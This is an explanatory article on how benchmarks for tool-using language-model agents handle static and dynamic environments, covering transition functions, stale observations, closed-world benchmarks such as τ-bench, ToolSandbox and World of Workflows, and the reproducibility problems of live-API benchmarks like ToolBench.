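# Static and dynamic environments in benchmarks for tool-using language-model agents

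## What makes an agent's environment static or dynamic

A tool-using agent is a language model that can operate software, such as a search engine, a customer database or a booking system. The text it generates may include a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments. A program called the scaffold executes the call and returns the result to the model, which then generates another call or a final answer. A benchmark gives such agents tasks in a real or simulated world and records how many they complete.

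Anyone who builds a benchmark for tool-using agents has to decide what in its environment can change, who can change it, and whether time passes while the model is generating text. These choices limit what we can infer from a score. If an agent books the right flight from a fixed timetable, we learn that it can search, compare and book, but not whether it would notice a fare rising halfway through. The usual labels, "static" and "dynamic", come from older work on artificial agents and cover several design choices that can be made separately.

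### The agent loop and the parts of a benchmark

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, set out the loop in a small amount of notation. The world has a state s, which is everything that the tools can read or alter: database records, messages, prices, files. The agent never sees s whole. It receives observations derived from s, and it chooses each action from the history of the run so far, meaning the task, the earlier observations, its own earlier actions and their results. An action is either a call to a tool d with arguments u, or a decision to finish with an answer. A call goes through the function

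Exec(d, u; s) → (f, s′)

where f is the feedback (data, text or an error code) and s′ is the world state after the call. A flight search returns a list and leaves the state alone, so s′ = s. A booking returns a confirmation, and s′ contains a reservation that s did not.

A benchmark task needs an initial state, a set of tools, an instruction in natural language and a grader. Some benchmarks add a user simulator, a second language model that plays the person who gave the instruction. In end-state grading, the grader checks the state of the world at the end of the run. Other graders check the sequence of tool calls or the wording of the answer.

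Russell and Norvig (1995) already described this basic structure in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*. Their simulator program gives each agent its percepts, collects an action from each, updates the state, and repeats until a stopping condition holds. An initial state and an update function define the environment, and a separate performance function scores the agents. The update function takes into account the agents' actions and, if the designer includes them, processes that are not considered agents, such as rain.

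Russell and Norvig also warn programmers not to let the agent read the simulator's state variable, because the agent must build its picture of the world from percepts alone. For a language model, that picture is largely the transcript of the run. A fare that a tool returned six calls ago is still there unchanged, and the agent can't tell from the text whether it is still correct. To keep its picture current, an agent needs to know what its own actions do and how the world changes independently of it. If nothing else changes the world, knowing the effects of its own actions is enough.

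### Definitions and transition functions

Russell and Norvig call an environment dynamic for an agent if it can change while that agent is deliberating, and static otherwise. They call it semidynamic if the environment does not change but the agent's score depends on how long it takes. They classify taxi driving and medical diagnosis as dynamic, chess without a clock as static, and chess with a clock as semidynamic.

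Chess is static even though the opponent also moves pieces, because the opponent waits for the agent to move and the position doesn't change while the agent is deciding. Whether an environment is static also depends on the agent. Fares that change once a minute are effectively fixed for a program that picks a flight in a millisecond, but they change about three times while a model generates three minutes of reasoning before calling the booking tool.

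For a tool-using agent, the plainest static world meets two conditions:

next state = T(s, a)

T(s, do nothing) = s

Here T is the transition function, which takes the present state and the agent's action and returns the state that follows. The Exec function of Xu and colleagues has this form, since only a call carries s to s′. In a dynamic world the next state has two further inputs:

next state = T(s, a, E, d)

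The delay d is the time between the agent's last observation and its action. E is the set of external events in that interval, meaning changes to the world state that the agent's own action did not cause. Some are random, such as another customer's purchase. Others depend only on elapsed time, such as a seat hold expiring after ten minutes.

A benchmark can include external events even if the time the agent spends thinking has no effect on the environment. In an example from *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey by Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, a robot moves around five locations, one per stage, and at each stage mail arrives in the mailroom with probability 0.2, regardless of the robot's location. An implicit-event model includes the arrival in the transition probabilities of the robot's move, while an explicit-event model keeps the two separate, with a probability of occurrence for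 each event and a rule for combining events with actions. In the implicit-event model, the next state still appears to be a random function of the current state s and the action a. The do-nothing condition separates the event from the effects of the robot's action, because mail can still arrive when the robot stays put.

The combining rule alone could give two benchmarks with identical events different scores. Suppose the robot tries to pick up mail in the same stage in which the mail arrives. It leaves with the mail only if the arrival comes first. A benchmark designer faces the same choice when the agent calls the booking tool in the same step that a script sells the last seat. If the booking runs first, the agent gets the seat. If the script runs first, the booking fails, even though the agent's information was correct when it chose the call and it had no chance to refresh it.

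An agent's thinking time matters when the environment keeps changing while the agent chooses an action. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Ramstedt and Pal, 2019) distinguishes turn-based interaction, in which the environment pauses while the agent selects an action, from real-time interaction, in which the two advance together and an action chosen in one state takes effect in the next. The paper proves that a turn-based simulator can reproduce the real-time case exactly if its state also includes the action that has been chosen but has not yet taken effect, which amounts to a delay of one step. A designer can therefore penalize thinking time without a running clock by delaying the effect of actions.

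In Ramstedt and Pal's experiments, Soft Actor-Critic, a learning algorithm for continuous control, performed worse in real-time versions of environments than in the turn-based originals, across eight training runs in each. They attribute the drop to the algorithm having to learn from data how the delay works, so its size doesn't predict the effect on language models. Their framework also gives the agent exactly one timestep to choose each action, whereas a language model may take three seconds over one call and three minutes over the next.

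*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses two short programs to contrast static and dynamic environments for language-model agents. In the ordinary program, the environment takes its step only after the agent finishes reasoning. In the paper's version, the reasoning has a limit. If the agent hasn't produced an action by then, the environment steps forward with a default action, such as continuing in the same direction. Wen, Ye and colleagues write that most existing work assumes an environment that changes only when the agent issues an action.

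An environment is synchronous if it advances only when the agent takes a step, as in the ordinary agent loop. In an asynchronous environment, time passes while the model is generating text. The textbook definition poorly fits synchronous environments with external events. Under that definition they are static, like chess, because nothing changes while the agent deliberates. But they can change during a step in which the agent does nothing, and benchmark authors often call them dynamic.

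### What the word "dynamic" runs together

Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STT-Arena*, use "dynamic" both for their own sudden changes, which break a plan midway, and for the continuously evolving world of the Gaia2 benchmark. Six questions separate the properties that the word can refer to:

- Is there a persistent world state, so that one call can alter what a later call returns?
- Who may change that state: the agent alone, a simulated user, other customers or programs, a script that the designer wrote?
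- Which clock drives the changes: the agent's own steps, a simulated clock, or wall-clock time, which is physical time including model generation and tool latency?
- Does anything announce a change, or does the agent have to discover it?
- Do the changes affect the data, the tools or the goal?
- Does the score depend on time?

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to book the cheapest direct flight from Lisbon to Vienna on 14 May. The database lists three, at €180, €210 and €260. The agent can search, look up a fare, book and cancel. The grader checks that the final database contains one new reservation, on the €180 flight, and no other changes. In this starting version, the database persists and only the agent writes to it, so the designer knows the correct final state before the run begins. The score doesn't depend on time, so the agent can search once, reason for an hour and then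 book.

Without persistent state, the tools return prewritten text. A booking call returns a confirmation number, but a later search still shows the seat as free. The grader can inspect only the calls and the agent's answer, so end-state grading could not detect that an agent had booked twice.

Suppose the database is restored and another customer can also write to it. While the agent compares flights, that customer buys the last €180 seat. The right outcome is now a reservation at €210, and the agent has to respond to the loss to reach it. The grader also becomes harder to write. If nobody takes the seat, but the €260 fare falls to €150 just after the agent books at €180, the grader needs a rule to decide whether the booking was a mistake. The rule has to specify whether the agent should get the cheapest fare at the moment of booking or at the end of the run, which the starting version didn't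 need to specify.

The choice of clock determines which agents lose the seat. If the sale follows the agent's third call, two models that make the same calls face the same environment, however long each takes. The sale might instead happen at 10:05 on the benchmark's simulated clock. If that clock advances one minute per call, the sale still depends on the number of calls, and an agent that makes five lookups before booking may miss a seat that an agent with two lookups gets. If the sale comes 90 seconds of wall-clock time after the start, a slow model, a busy server or a long stretch of reasoning can each make the agent miss the seat. The same model may then pass one day and fail the next for reasons unrelated to its choices.

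The skill a task tests depends partly on whether the agent is notified of the change. If a message says the seat has gone, the agent only has to use the information it has been given. If the booking tool returns an error, the agent has to recover after acting on outdated information. The change is hardest to notice when there is no message or error, as when the fare rises to €240, above the €210 alternative, and the tool completes the booking at the new price. An agent that looks up the fare again before booking will avoid this, and one that reads the confirmation closely can still cancel if the airline allows it.

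All of these variations concern data. The airline could also keep every fare the same but rename an argument of the booking tool or take the search tool out of service. Checking the fares again would not help, and the agent would have to find another way to make the same reservation. Or the user could write midway through the task that the trip has moved to 15 May. The previously correct reservation would then be wrong, even though the database and tools had not changed.

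In the last case, the fares, the tools and the request are fixed again, but the grader deducts a point for every minute or voids any run longer than five minutes. The task is now semidynamic, like chess with a clock, because time affects the score but not the environment. Xu and colleagues' objective can represent this, since it subtracts a weighted cost from the task reward and they list latency among the costs. Such a task rewards faster agents but gives them no reason to check anything twice.

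The six answers are not fully independent, since another customer can't change anything without a persistent state. Otherwise, designers can combine them fairly freely. For example, a world might have frequent events but no time pressure, or the reverse.

### How quickly an observation goes stale

A stale read is an earlier observation that is no longer true when the agent acts on it. The following calculation is an illustration with assumed rates, not a measurement of any benchmark. Suppose that relevant changes, meaning those that would make the earlier reading wrong for the decision at hand, arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate λ. The waiting time until the next change then follows an exponential distribution, which *Decision-Theoretic Planning* also offers as one way to place events within a unit of time. The chance that no change arrives during a delay d is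 e^(−λd), so

P(stale) = 1 − e^(−λd)

If a relevant change happens once every ten minutes on average, λ is 0.1 per minute. An agent that reads a fare, generates text for 90 seconds and then books will act on a stale fare about 14% of the time. With a 10-second gap, this falls to about 1.7%. The risk grows with the number of readings a plan depends on. If an itinerary depends on five fares, each 90 seconds old and changing independently at that rate, the chance that at least one has changed is about 53%.

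The same formula can be used to value an extra read of the fare. Suppose the agent rereads the fare just before booking, cutting the gap from 90 seconds to 10. The risk of booking on a stale fare falls by about 12 percentage points, so the extra read is worth making if it costs less than roughly an eighth of what such a booking would cost.

In a static environment (λ = 0), the risk is zero after any delay, so a second read has no value, and it lowers the score if the grader penalizes extra calls. A static benchmark therefore gives no credit for checking again before an irreversible step, and it may rank a careful agent below an equally capable careless one.

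The assumptions behind the formula will often fail. Real fares may change in bursts or at fixed hours, and a fare may rise and fall back before the agent acts, making the old reading correct again. More important for benchmarks, d is measured on the clock that drives the world. In a synchronous world, 90 seconds of text generation add nothing to the risk, which depends on the number of steps between the reading and the action.

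A designer may also replace the random arrivals with a trigger, a rule that changes the world state or the available tools once its condition holds. A trigger can fire in every run just after the agent looks up the fare, so no rate λ describes it. The resulting score is evidence of how well the agent copes with a disruptive change, but not of how often such changes would disrupt it in ordinary use, which depends on how frequently the real world changes and how long the agent takes.

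### A precedent from planning research

Looking up a fare again is a small example of an agent interrupting its work to reconsider what it is doing. Around 1990, planning researchers studied how often an agent should do this. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a testbed for the question, with a simulated robot in a dynamic, unpredictable world and adjustable parameters for both. The robot carries or pushes tiles around a grid to fill holes and steers around obstacles, while objects appear and disappear at rates the researcher sets. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the right strategy for managing deliberation would depend largely on the characteristics of the environment.

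Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested agents in a simplified Tileworld. They found that an agent's performance depended on how fast the world changed and how often the agent reconsidered its plan, and that a tendency to stay with existing goals could improve performance.

Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, replicated and extended their work in a richer version of the testbed, where the robot also had to manage fuel and could choose between better and worse ways to fill a hole. She tested every combination of 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change, running 51 trials of 80,000 clock ticks for each. The agents ranged from the most committed, which seldom reconsidered its options before completing its current plan, to the least committed, which always stopped to weigh the changes it perceived.

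On average, commitment never hurt within the range Pollack tested, but its benefit depended on how fast the world changed. As the rate of change rose, the most committed agent's advantage over the least committed one grew, peaked and then shrank. Pollack attributes this to two opposing effects. In a slow world, ignoring new options helps little because few appear and the agent has time to consider them. As the pace rises, deliberation uses up time the agent needs for acting, so ignoring new options helps more. But the agent also completes a smaller share of its possible tasks, so each missed opportunity does more harm, which eventually reduces the benefit of ignoring options.

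The parallel with language-model agents is loose. Pollack describes Tileworld as "highly artificial", having deliberately given up realism for control over the environment. Reconsidering took planning time in Tileworld, while for a language model it takes generated text and extra tool calls, and the rate of change at which it stops being worthwhile could be quite different. Still, her results suggest caution when comparing agents at a single rate of change, since the gap between them may widen or close at another. The difference between her two extreme agents was statistically significant at every rate except the slowest and the fastest. In the slowest world, scores varied too much from trial to trial because an agent could sometimes succeed at every task. In the fastest, both agents failed at nearly everything, so the two strategies could no longer be distinguished by their scores.

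## Closed worlds that only the agent changes

A closed world is the easiest static environment to build for a tool-using agent. The designers write all the records in advance and only the agent can change them, so the world is cheap to run and easy to reset and grade. Most early tool-use benchmarks took this form, and some new ones still do. *T1-Bench* (2026), which simulates customer service in several domains, reports that its deterministic datasets and executable tools make it reproducible.

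### Comparing a call with a reference call

Some early benchmarks have no lasting world state. The model receives a request and tool descriptions and generates a call. The grader compares the call's tool name and arguments with a reference that an annotator wrote.

*API-Bank* (2023) tests whether a model can plan a series of calls, retrieve the right tool and call it. It was published when researchers were still asking whether language models could use tools at all, and it reports that GPT-3 Davinci had almost no ability to do so. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2025) points out that API-Bank follows dialogues its designers wrote beforehand and scores each turn separately. A model that gets the second turn wrong loses the mark for that turn, but at the fifth turn it sees the same four prewritten turns it would have seen after a correct answer.

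Hui and colleagues list API-Bank as having no environment, while Lu and colleagues count it among the benchmarks whose tools can modify a world state. Both descriptions can be right, because even if a tool writes to a database, a model on a fixed dialogue never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes.

The 2024 version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, as Lu and colleagues describe it, also had no dialogue. Each of its 2,000 test cases was a single, self-contained request. The grader either parsed the model's call and compared its structure with the reference, or executed the call and compared the result. The average case involved 0.78 calls, presumably because some cases offered only irrelevant tools and the right response was to call none. The leaderboard has since changed, so a score means little without the version number. Hui and colleagues class the fourth version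 as a static environment with state checks.

Matching calls tests whether a model can choose a tool and fill in its arguments, but not whether it can use what the tool returns. Lu and colleagues found that two open model families, Gorilla and Command-R, could not take in tool responses. Command-R scored 52.6 out of 100 on their single-call tasks and 12.7 on tasks with several calls, so a test that stopped after the first call would have missed most of that weakness.

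### Tools that depend on one another

ToolSandbox, built by Lu and colleagues, simulates a phone with 34 tools for contacts, messages, reminders, settings and similar functions. Of these tools, 44% inspect, depend on or change a world state that lasts through the run. The dependencies between tools are implicit. For example, a user may ask the agent to text a friend while the phone's cellular service is off, without mentioning the service. The first attempt to send the message fails with a connection error, and the agent has to work out that it should switch the service on and try again. If the phone is in low-battery mode, the agent can't switch the service on until it turns that mode off.

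Lu and colleagues grade runs by milestones, which are events that must happen in a successful run. They don't use a single reference sequence because an agent can send the same text message through many different sequences of actions. In the simpler version of the task, the agent must change the cellular setting to "on" and look up the contact, in either order. It must then call the messaging tool with the correct arguments. After that, the message database must contain a message with the exact phone number and roughly the right text. Each milestone has a similarity measure that ranges from 0 to 1. The grader looks for the assignment of milestones to turns that gives the highest average similarity while respecting the required order.

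Minefields are events that must not happen. In one scenario, a task requires the current time, but the designers have withheld the tool that gives it. Any call to the tool that subtracts two timestamps must then contain an invented argument. GPT-4 made that call and scored zero. The full score is

score = score₊ × I(score₋ = 0)

where score₊ is the average similarity to the milestones, score₋ is the same quantity for the minefields, and I equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

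GPT-4o had the highest average across the 1,032 scenarios, at 73.0. These models date from 2024 and their absolute scores are outdated, but one result is still relevant to the benchmark's design. In scenarios with state dependencies, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet (82.6 and 84.5) outscored GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus (69.2 and 74.5). Lu and colleagues attribute this to parallel tool calls. The larger models often issued several calls at once even when one depended on another, such as switching on the Wi-Fi and running a search that needs it. Whenever the execution environment detects such a conflict, it makes the calls collide so that an agent can't succeed by luck. Timing matters only between the agent's own calls.

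A few of ToolSandbox's tools, including the weather search, call live web services, so its world is not completely closed. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes results harder to reproduce. They leave out tools such as timers, which start a process and interrupt the agent later, because the interruption would be a new problem for both the model and the program that runs it.

### From the initial state to the grade

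End-state grading ignores the steps an agent takes. AppWorld (Trivedi et al., 2024) has an agent write code that calls simplified versions of nine everyday applications, including Amazon, Gmail, Venmo and Spotify. According to the summary in *ProST* (2025), AppWorld's 750 tasks involve an average of 1.8 applications, 9.8 calls and about 50 lines of code. For each task, annotators wrote assertions about the final database, and the agent succeeds if all of them hold.

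*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent in customer service for a shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). The agent uses tools to read and write a database, and it must follow a written policy. A language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see. The tools are deterministic, so the same call on the same database always has the same effect, but the customer's wording varies from run to run.

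In one of the shop tasks, the initial database contains a delivered order for a customer called Mei Davis. The order includes a $54.04 water bottle. Her instruction is to return the bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts.

The agent has the policy and the tools but knows nothing about Mei. It has to identify her by email address, or by name and postcode, then read her order and look up the other versions of the bed and the chair. The policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so she has to choose. The exchange would save her $41.64, less than the refund on the bottle. The agent should tell her both figures, describe the return, obtain an explicit yes, and call the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and her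 credit card. The order's status then changes to "return requested", the simulated customer ends the conversation, and the grader computes

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the reference database, and 0 otherwise. To score 1 in Mei's case, the return must be the only write. The second factor is 1 if the agent's messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The agent may read any records in any order.

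In the τ-bench paper, Yao and colleagues describe a grader that compares databases, so the agent is free in what it reads and only the net effect of its writes has to match. Lu and colleagues write that the benchmark requires an agent's actions to match one predetermined sequence, which doesn't fit that description. Yao and colleagues concede that a full mark doesn't guarantee that the agent acted properly. If the agent returned the bottle without waiting for Mei to say yes, it would break the policy but leave exactly the same database.

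### Why the reference needs a frozen world

Suppose the shop cut the price of the cheapest office chair by $15 while Mei was typing. The exchange would now save her $56.64, more than the return. An agent that checked the prices again and made the exchange would do what she asked but score zero, while one that relied on its earlier reading would score one. If another customer placed an unrelated order during the conversation, the final database would differ from the reference, and every agent would fail.

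The grader can therefore use a single reference database only because the agent alone changes the shop's records. A designer could allow some outside changes by applying the same scripted events to the reference copy. This works for the other customer's order, which doesn't affect what Mei should do, but not for the price cut, where the grader would need a rule about timing, as with the falling fare to Vienna.

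Assertions are somewhat less sensitive to changes made by others. A test that Mei's order has the status "return requested" would still pass after a stranger's purchase. However, an assertion detects only what its author thought to check, whereas a full comparison also detects an agent that cancels somebody else's order by mistake. ToolSandbox can check for such side effects by looking for any change to a given database between two milestones. Like a full comparison, this check is reliable only if nobody but the agent writes to that database, because it would count anyone's change as the agent's.

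The time in τ-bench is also fixed. The airline policy sets it at 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024, and it doesn't advance during the conversation. Customers may cancel any booking within 24 hours of making it, and a booking that qualifies at the start of a conversation still qualifies at the end. The agent can't miss the deadline by taking too long, though it can still misapply the rule.

Even when only the agent changes the world, it takes work to write tasks with a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected every task with a success rate at or near zero to check whether the instruction caused the failures. When they later examined 40 failed runs of GPT-4o, they found that four were still caused by a typo or an ambiguity in the customer's instruction.

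### What the design measures well

When only the agent can change the environment, a failure has few possible causes, and an analyst can usually find the right one. Of the other 36 failures in that sample, about 55% came from a wrong argument in a tool call or wrong information given to the customer, 25% from a wrong decision, such as exchanging one item when the policy allows only one exchange per order, and 19% from completing only part of a request. GPT-4o made 0.46 calls with invented identifiers per shop task, and GPT-3.5 Turbo made 2.08.

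Removing the policy from the prompt isolates rule-following just as easily. Without it, GPT-4o's score fell from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks, but from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, where the rules on baggage and refunds are harder to guess. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost only 1.2 points on the airline tasks, from 10.8% to 9.6%. Yao and colleagues infer that it couldn't use the complicated airline rules even when it had them.

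A closed world is also well suited to measuring repeatability. Yao and colleagues define pass^k as the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The benchmark's figure is the average over tasks. An agent that solves a task in six of eight attempts has a pass^1 of 75% and a pass^2 of 15/28, or about 54%. The more familiar pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, would be about 96% for k = 2. A company that lets an agent handle refunds cares about the first of these, since a customer doesn't get several tries.

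GPT-4o's pass^1 in the shop was 61%, and its pass^8 was below 25%. If the agent had had an independent 61% chance of success on every attempt at every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%. So the agent was reliable on some tasks, and very inconsistent or almost always unsuccessful on others. This inference is possible because the database and the customer's instruction were the same in every attempt. If prices had changed between attempts, those changes could have caused some of the inconsistency.

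Scores rose within a year. In the original τ-bench paper, GPT-4o scored 61% in the shop and 35% at the airline. Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), reports 74% and 56% for GPT-4.1. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the successor uses corrected tasks and a newer model as the customer. These models are now old, so their scores don't show what current agents can do.

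The simulated customer may limit how high scores can go. Barres and colleagues had annotators check conversations for the customer's mistakes, and the annotators found errors that made the task impossible in 6 of 50 shop conversations and 13 of 100 airline conversations. With that customer, even a perfect agent would score only about 88% on the shop tasks and 87% on the airline tasks, though the samples are small. Above those levels, a difference between two agents could reflect the simulator more than the agents.

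### The price of a second look

As in any static environment, an agent gains nothing in these benchmarks by rereading a record or watching for changes. Speed doesn't affect the score in τ-bench either, although Yao and colleagues say some planning methods might be too slow to help a customer in real time.

The design neither rewards nor penalizes rereading a record as long as only the end state counts. In Mei's task, a cautious agent might reread the order and the two product records just before the return. These three calls do not lower its score unless the agent reaches the limit of 30 actions per task.

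Scoring by the number of steps would penalize this caution. If each call lowered the score by 0.01, the cautious agent would lose 0.03 in every run. In a real shop, where acting on an outdated record might lose the agent the whole point, the three calls would be worth making if they removed a 3% risk of doing so. Training an agent on the step-based score would therefore teach it to skip a check that is sensible in many real shops.

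Lu and colleagues avoid most of this problem by measuring the number of turns separately. They note that Claude 3 Opus needed fewer turns than GPT-4o and call this higher efficiency, which is a fair description in a closed world. Where records can change, an agent might take fewer turns because it skipped useless steps or because it skipped checks, and the number of turns doesn't show which.

### When the user can also change the world

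The definition of a static environment is harder to apply when the customer also has tools. Barres and colleagues added a telecom domain to τ²-bench in which the agent has 13 tools for operating the phone company's customer system, and the simulated customer has 30 for operating a simulated phone. If the customer's mobile data isn't working, the agent may need to enable roaming in the company's records and persuade the customer to turn off airplane mode, which only the customer can do.

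A generator builds the tasks by combining small problems. Each problem has a function that creates it, such as switching airplane mode on, a function that solves it, and an assertion about the final state, such as the phone having service. The generator produces 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. It confirms that each task remains unsolved until all the solutions have run, and that the assertions then hold. This check, like Mei's reference database, assumes that nothing else interferes. In the telecom domain, the assertions alone decide success. The shop and the airline keep the older method. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) says that a pass there requires the agent to leave the database in the correct final state and communicate all essential information.

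Barres and colleagues call the shared world of τ²-bench dynamic, while Hui and colleagues class the benchmark as static. It is static under the textbook definition, as chess is, because only one party acts per turn. But the customer's actions are external events, and a world that both the agent and the customer can change isn't closed in the way τ-bench's is. τ²-bench is best described as a synchronous environment with external events.

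The designers let the customer use tools only in response to the agent's requests, so most changes to the phone are ones the agent has just asked for. The agent still has to find out whether the customer did as asked, and the customer's reply may be its only evidence. This tests to some extent whether an agent checks that its requests were carried out, but it provides little evidence of whether the agent would notice a change that nobody had prompted.

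GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. To find out why the domain was hard, Barres and colleagues ran a version without a customer, in which the agent received a written summary of the problem and controlled all the tools. Success rates in the normal version, with a customer, were 18 percentage points lower for GPT-4.1 and 25 points lower for o4-mini.

The comparison changes two things at once, so the drop can't be attributed to sharing a world with somebody else alone. With a customer present, another party writes to the state, and the agent also has to get information and give instructions through conversation. Barres and colleagues attribute the drop to communication and coordination, which seems right because the customer does little unprompted. In both versions, success also fell as tasks needed more actions, so the customer wasn't the only difficulty.

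### When one action changes many records

*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in an environment where only the agent acts but can't see all the effects of its actions. The environment runs on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage IT equipment, support requests and staff accounts. It contains more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, which are procedures that start automatically when a record meets some condition. One workflow can trigger another.

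In the main example, an agent has to assign two pieces of equipment to a user whose security clearance is just high enough for both. A hidden workflow lowers a user's clearance by one level when that user holds more than three items. The first assignment takes the user over this limit, so the clearance drops. A second workflow then removes any equipment that the user is no longer cleared to hold. The agent's second assignment breaks the rule against giving equipment to someone whose clearance is too low, although both calls return a success message.

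In 50 of the benchmark's 234 tasks, the agent carries out a procedure of about 13 steps under constraints such as the clearance rule. Gupta and colleagues ran these 50 tasks with two kinds of feedback. In the first, the agent saw only the ordinary tool responses. In the second, it also received an audit log that listed the changes to the database after each action, including those made by the workflows. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent reached the goal, and the share in which it did so without violating a constraint.

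| Model | Goal reached, tool responses | Without violation, tool responses | Goal reached, audit log | Without violation, audit log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

With tool responses alone, the best model completed four of the 50 tasks cleanly. The tasks are five versions each of ten templates, so small differences between models mean little. The gain from the audit log is more convincing because it appears in all four models.

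In a separate set of tasks, models read a finished sequence of actions and had to identify the constraint it had violated and the action responsible. GPT-5.1 succeeded in 4% of cases from tool responses and 42% with the log. Predicting every database change that a series of actions would cause was harder still, and models were completely right less than 10% of the time on average. In one example from the paper, a single update leaves 88 entries in the log.

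This world is still static as long as the workflows finish before the agent acts again. Gupta and colleagues treat the workflows' effects as part of the same step. A workflow that ran on a schedule, or ten minutes after its trigger, would make the world dynamic.

Even so, the agent's earlier observations go out of date, as when it reads a clearance level and then takes an action that changes it. The stale-read formula gives a risk of zero here because it counts only outside changes that happen over time. A second read is therefore worthless in a static world only if the agent can predict the effects of its own actions. It can in Mei's shop, where a return changes the order as the policy describes, but not in World of Workflows, where looking up the user's clearance between the two assignments could reveal the problem before the agent broke the rule.

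Gupta and colleagues report that the models generally didn't try to reason about violations or reverse them. Constraints made some tasks impossible, and no model identified these tasks as impossible, although the prompt told the models to report such cases. Missing information explains only part of the failure, since the best model completed 30% of the tasks without a violation even when the log included every relevant change.

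## Live services that change outside the evaluator's control

Some benchmarks connect the agent to real services instead of building their own world. The agent searches today's flights or opens a public website, and it encounters the same data and faults as any customer. The designers avoid writing thousands of records, but they give up control of the world state. Other people, companies and automated programs can change the data, the tools or the permission to use them at any moment of wall-clock time, without notice. Such a world is dynamic under the textbook definition, but the evaluator doesn't choose the changes and can't repeat them for the next model, and usually nobody records them.

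### How ToolBench became hard to reproduce

ToolBench, released by Qin and colleagues in 2023, gives models access to more than 16,000 real APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data or actions from another. Months later, for *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reran two models with ToolBench's settings on one group of 200 tasks. Each model used either a single chain of reasoning or a depth-first search, which lets it return to an earlier step when an attempt fails. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed.

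| Model and strategy | Published | Rerun | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, single chain | 41.5 | 35.2 | −6.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, search | 54.5 | 53.2 | −1.3 |
| ToolLLaMA, single chain | 25.0 | 15.0 | −10.0 |
| ToolLLaMA, search | 57.0 | 34.0 | −23.0 |

In the published figures, ToolLLaMA with search comes first. In the rerun it falls just below GPT-3.5 Turbo without search.

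Guo and colleagues tested how many APIs still worked by having GPT-4 Turbo write calls from the APIs' documentation and sorting the responses by keyword. Of 16,464 calls, 7,311 (44.4%) succeeded. Changes to the services explain only some of the other 55.6%. About a quarter of all calls (4,247) failed because of errors in the benchmark's local copy of the documentation, which Guo and colleagues later fixed. Another 22% failed because the service was unreachable, the API no longer existed or something was wrong with the parameters, and 6% lacked authorization. Some of these failures may have been temporary, such as timeouts, and some of the parameter errors may have been GPT-4 Turbo's own. There is also no matching scan from the release date, so it is unclear from these figures how many of the APIs had ever worked.

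The grader was also unstable. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged whether each task was solvable and whether the answer solved it. Any task it labelled unsolvable counted as a pass, whatever the answer. Guo and colleagues ran each strategy three times on the same 200 tasks. The grader labelled 23 to 40 tasks unsolvable in the single-chain runs and 54 to 68 in the search runs. It accepted 16 to 20 answers as solutions in the single-chain runs and 17 to 22 in the search runs. Search's apparent advantage, about 17 points on average, therefore came mostly from the grader labelling more tasks unsolvable.

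Pass rates across three identical runs ranged from 31.5% to 37.5% for the single chain and from 46.5% to 55% for search. The two GPT-3.5 Turbo declines in the table are about the size of this noise or smaller. ToolLLaMA's 23-point fall is much larger than any spread that Guo and colleagues measured, so something had probably changed. However, the rerun can't separate the effect of the APIs from that of the grader.

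Guo and colleagues isolated the effect of the APIs in a further experiment, in which they switched to a better grader and disabled 10%, 20% and 50% of the working tools. Scores fell considerably as more tools failed. Outages alone can therefore lower a score, though their share of ToolLLaMA's decline remains unknown.

### Stored and simulated responses

StableToolBench puts a server between the agent and the APIs. When the agent makes a call, the server looks for a stored response to a call with the same API and arguments. If there is none, it calls the real API. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a plausible response from the API's documentation and up to five stored examples. The server saves the new response, so the next agent that makes the same call gets the same answer. In February 2024 the server held 164,980 stored responses.

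Guo and colleagues also used a vote among three models to select the solvable tasks, which left 765 of the original 1,100, and replaced the grader with GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with human labels on 74% of a small sample, compared with 68% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it is still far from reliable.

Using the new server, Guo and colleagues repeated the outage test on eight combinations of model and strategy. When half of the tools failed, every combination scored within two points of its result without failures. GPT-4 with search, for example, went from 69.7% to 69.9%. The largest difference at any failure rate was 3.5 points.

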